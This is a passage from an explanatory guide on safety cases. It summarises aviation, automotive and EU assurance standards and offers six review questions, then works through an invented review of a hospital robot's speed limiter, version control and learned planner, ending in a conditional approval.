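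Other objections concern the standard itself. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the usual notations to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on inductive argument, in which good reasons support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Such support may be all anyone can offer for a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby write that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, and their 2024 paper mainly addresses conventional systems. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti expect some uncertainty to remain whatever developers do, because the systems and their surroundings are so complex. They recommend revisiting the case repeatedly and being open about how strong its claims are (*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, 2025).

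There is also little evidence that safety cases of any style make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who support them, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, not because studies have shown that they work. Assurance 2.0 is therefore not a proven method. Its separate checks are still worth using because they take little effort and address flaws that reviewers have found in real cases.

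### What standards ask for

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets fewer objectives for software whose failure would do less harm. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) give the totals in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, and slides by Rushby (2017) also give the number of objectives that someone independent has to check.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
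|---|---|---|
| A (most critical) | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

Level B has only two fewer objectives than level A, but 12 fewer need an independent check. For the most critical software, the standard evidently emphasizes who does the checking as well as what they check. It is less clear whether the numbers are right. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the faults those objectives address.

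DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, allows manufacturers to use formal methods for some objectives that they would otherwise meet by review or testing. They have to justify that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false, and state and justify the method's assumptions. They must still run some tests on the real computer.

For driverless vehicles, the American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists topics the case must cover but does not require a specific number of test miles.

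Rules for learned components are newer. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in 2024, calls for an assurance argument about the AI in a road vehicle. Under AMLAS, a University of York method on which Habli and colleagues build, developers justify the data they used for training and testing, and the safety requirements they set for the model. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The hospital robot's manufacturer therefore has another reason to put safety functions in the limiter and the brake, which don't learn.

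### Six questions for each claim

None of these standards tells a reviewer how to compare a proof with a trial. The following questions, taken in order, make the comparison easier:

1. Which deployment does the claim name? If the claim says only "the robot" or "the model", the reviewer should ask for versions, settings and place of use. Evidence about a different deployment needs an argument that it still applies.
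2. What makes the claim true? It may be a proof, a mechanism that blocks the unwanted act, or only the expectation that a model or a company will behave well.
3. What does the claim assume, and who checked that? An assumption that nobody has checked is often the weakest part of a strong guarantee. Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react was one.
4. Is the evidence of the type the claim needs? A claim with the word "never" needs a proof or an enforced constraint. A claim about a rate needs trials that resemble real use, and a claim about people needs evidence that involves people.
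5. What happens if the claim is false? If another safeguard would prevent the harm, weaker evidence may be enough. If nothing else would, the reviewer should ask for more.
6. Which change would end the claim? The case should name the changes and the person who has to notice them. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", which concerns how long an outdated assumption goes unnoticed.

A reviewer who starts with the fourth question can waste days assessing the quality of a proof before finding that it applies to an old version.

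### Reviewing the hospital robot

The hospital asks an outside engineer to review the robot's safety case. All the figures in this review are invented. The robot meets about 25 people an hour and works ten hours a day.

Since writing its original claims, the manufacturer has added a slower speed limit near people and retrained the planner. The limiter, now version 2.5, never passes a command above 1 metre per second in either direction, or above 0.5 when the scanner reports an object within 3 metres. The approved list contains version 7 of the planner and the new version 8.

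| Question | (a) The limiter keeps to its limits | (b) The robot runs only approved versions | (c) The robot gives way to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which deployment? | Limiter 2.5 with any planner | This robot's start-up program and security chip | Planner version 8, on two wards, by day |
| What makes it true? | A proof, and the lack of any other route to the motors | A check that keeps the motors off | Only the planner's training |
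| What does it assume, and who checked? | The scanner reports nearby objects; nobody checked | The list is up to date; one release manager checked | The trials resemble ordinary days; hospital staff checked |
| Is the evidence the right type? | Yes for commands, no for collisions | Yes for the version, no for its safety | Yes for a rate, no for "always" |
| What if it is false? | The robot may go too fast near people | The trials may not apply, but the limiter and brake still work | The brake has to stop the robot |
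| What would end it? | A new limiter or motor controller | A change to the start-up program, or a broken signature scheme | Retraining, or a move to another ward |

The proof behind claim (a) is excellent. Three separate checkers accept it, an independent assessor wrote the specification, and the robot runs the same version that the proof covers. The reviewer therefore turns to the assumption that the scanner reports nearby objects, which the case supports only with the supplier's data sheet.

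Maintenance records covering 300 months of the same scanner's use on other robots show six occasions when a dirty lens or a knocked mounting made it report a clear corridor when someone was there. Staff took four hours on average to notice. At that rate, one robot would have 0.24 such faults a year, lasting about an hour in total. In that hour it would meet 24 people at up to 1 metre per second. The limiter would be working as the proof guarantees, and the emergency brake would not help because it uses the same scanner.

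The proof deserves almost full weight for the claim as written, but very little as evidence that the robot will not hit a patient at speed. Checking it with a fourth proof-checking kernel would not reduce the risk to the 24 people a year the robot meets while its scanner is blind. The reviewer asks for a small reflector on the robot's frame, at the edge of the scanner's view. If the scanner stops reporting the reflector at the right distance, the limiter stops the robot. Engineers cover, knock and tilt the scanner in 200 ways, and the new check detects 190 of them within a second. If real faults are similar, the number of people the robot meets while the scanner is blind falls to a little over one a year.

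Claim (b) is also true. The start-up check works, and the chip's signed report matches the approved list every morning. To look for defeaters, the reviewer writes a countercase, in which they argue that the robot will injure someone while running an approved version. For this, the reviewer looks for kinds of people the test records don't cover. None of the 2,000 encounters with version 7 involved anyone sitting or lying on the floor.

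The reviewer asks for a trial with a child-sized dummy sitting in the corridor. In 11 of 20 runs, version 7 treats the dummy as a box and drives on until the brake stops the robot. Version 7 is therefore unsafe, even though it is on the approved list. Claim (b) is only as useful as that list, and one release manager at the manufacturer can add a version to it without anyone else's agreement.

Claim (c) is only a promise about the planner, and the old encounters do not count towards it because they came from version 7. The manufacturer has run new trials with version 8. Ceiling cameras recorded 6,000 encounters over 24 days on two wards, so the record would include any collision. Hospital staff watched the recordings and found no failure to give way. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is one in 2,000 encounters.

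The hardest cases are rare on ordinary days, so the manufacturer also staged 600 encounters with dummies on the floor and with volunteers who used crutches or pushed beds. The robot gave way every time, which puts an upper limit of one in 200 on its failure rate in these cases. The reviewer would have learned less from more ordinary encounters, because anyone would expect further successes after the first 6,000.

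One failure in 2,000 encounters could mean one every eight days, so the reviewer asks what would happen after a failure. Engineers replace the planner with a program that always drives straight ahead, and send the robot towards dummies 300 times, including dummies on the floor. The brake stops the robot every time, which puts an upper limit of 1% on the brake's failure rate. Together, the two limits allow at most one contact in 200,000 encounters, or about one every two years, with at least 90% confidence. This estimate is too optimistic if the planner and the brake tend to fail in the same scenes. It also leaves out scanner faults, which the reviewer has counted separately.

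Of the three claims, this promise has the best evidence about whether patients will get hurt, because the trials tested the real scanner, planner and brakes together among real patients. The trials cannot show that the robot always gives way, so the reviewer asks the manufacturer to reword the claim to say that, on these two wards by day, version 8 fails to give way in at most one encounter in 2,000, with 95% confidence.

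### The decision and its conditions

The case could still be wrong in a way that nobody has noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple formula for including that possibility:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

Here *P* is the reviewer's confidence that the case is right, *R*₁ is the risk if it is right and *R*₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose *P* is 0.95 and the reviewer expects 0.02 injuries a year if the case is right and 1 if it is wrong. The total is (0.95 × 0.02) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.019 + 0.05 = 0.069 injuries a year, most of which comes from the chance that the case is wrong.

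Halving *R*₁ with better components would reduce the total only to about 0.06. Running the robot at half speed and keeping it off the children's ward would make an unnoticed mistake less harmful. If that reduced *R*₂ to 0.2, the total would fall to 0.029. These inputs are guesses, and Graydon and Holloway's warnings apply to them, so the reviewer uses the formula to compare restrictions, not to decide whether the robot passes.

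Slides from NCC Group (2024) suggest that the evaluator's report should end in a personal judgement, beginning "I judge the proposed system to be". The hospital's reviewer writes:

> I judge the robot, with planner version 8 and limiter version 2.6, to be adequately safe for carrying medicines and linen on the two trial wards, by day, at up to 0.5 metres per second, for six months. I do not accept the case for planner version 7.

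Limiter version 2.6 contains the reflector check and the lower top speed, so the robot counts as a new deployment. The reviewer accepts the earlier trials because the only change is that the new version slows or stops the robot in more situations. Stopping can also cause harm, so hospital staff will watch the robot for its first week to make sure it does not block doorways.

The approval has these conditions:

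- Before the first delivery, the manufacturer proves version 2.6 against the revised specification and takes planner version 7 off the approved list. The hospital's inspector then loads version 7 and confirms that the motors stay off.
- Nobody adds a planner to the list without the inspector's signature as well as the release manager's.
- Each morning, a porter holds a board in front of the scanner and checks that the robot reports it.
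- The inspector reviews every emergency stop for a person. Nine or more in a month suspend the approval, because a robot that failed to give way once in 2,000 encounters would reach nine less than 2% of the time.
- If the robot touches anyone, it stays out of service until the inspector has seen the camera recording and the raw logs.
- The approval ends if the manufacturer retrains the planner or changes the scanner, brakes or motor controller, or if the hospital wants to use the robot at night or on another ward.
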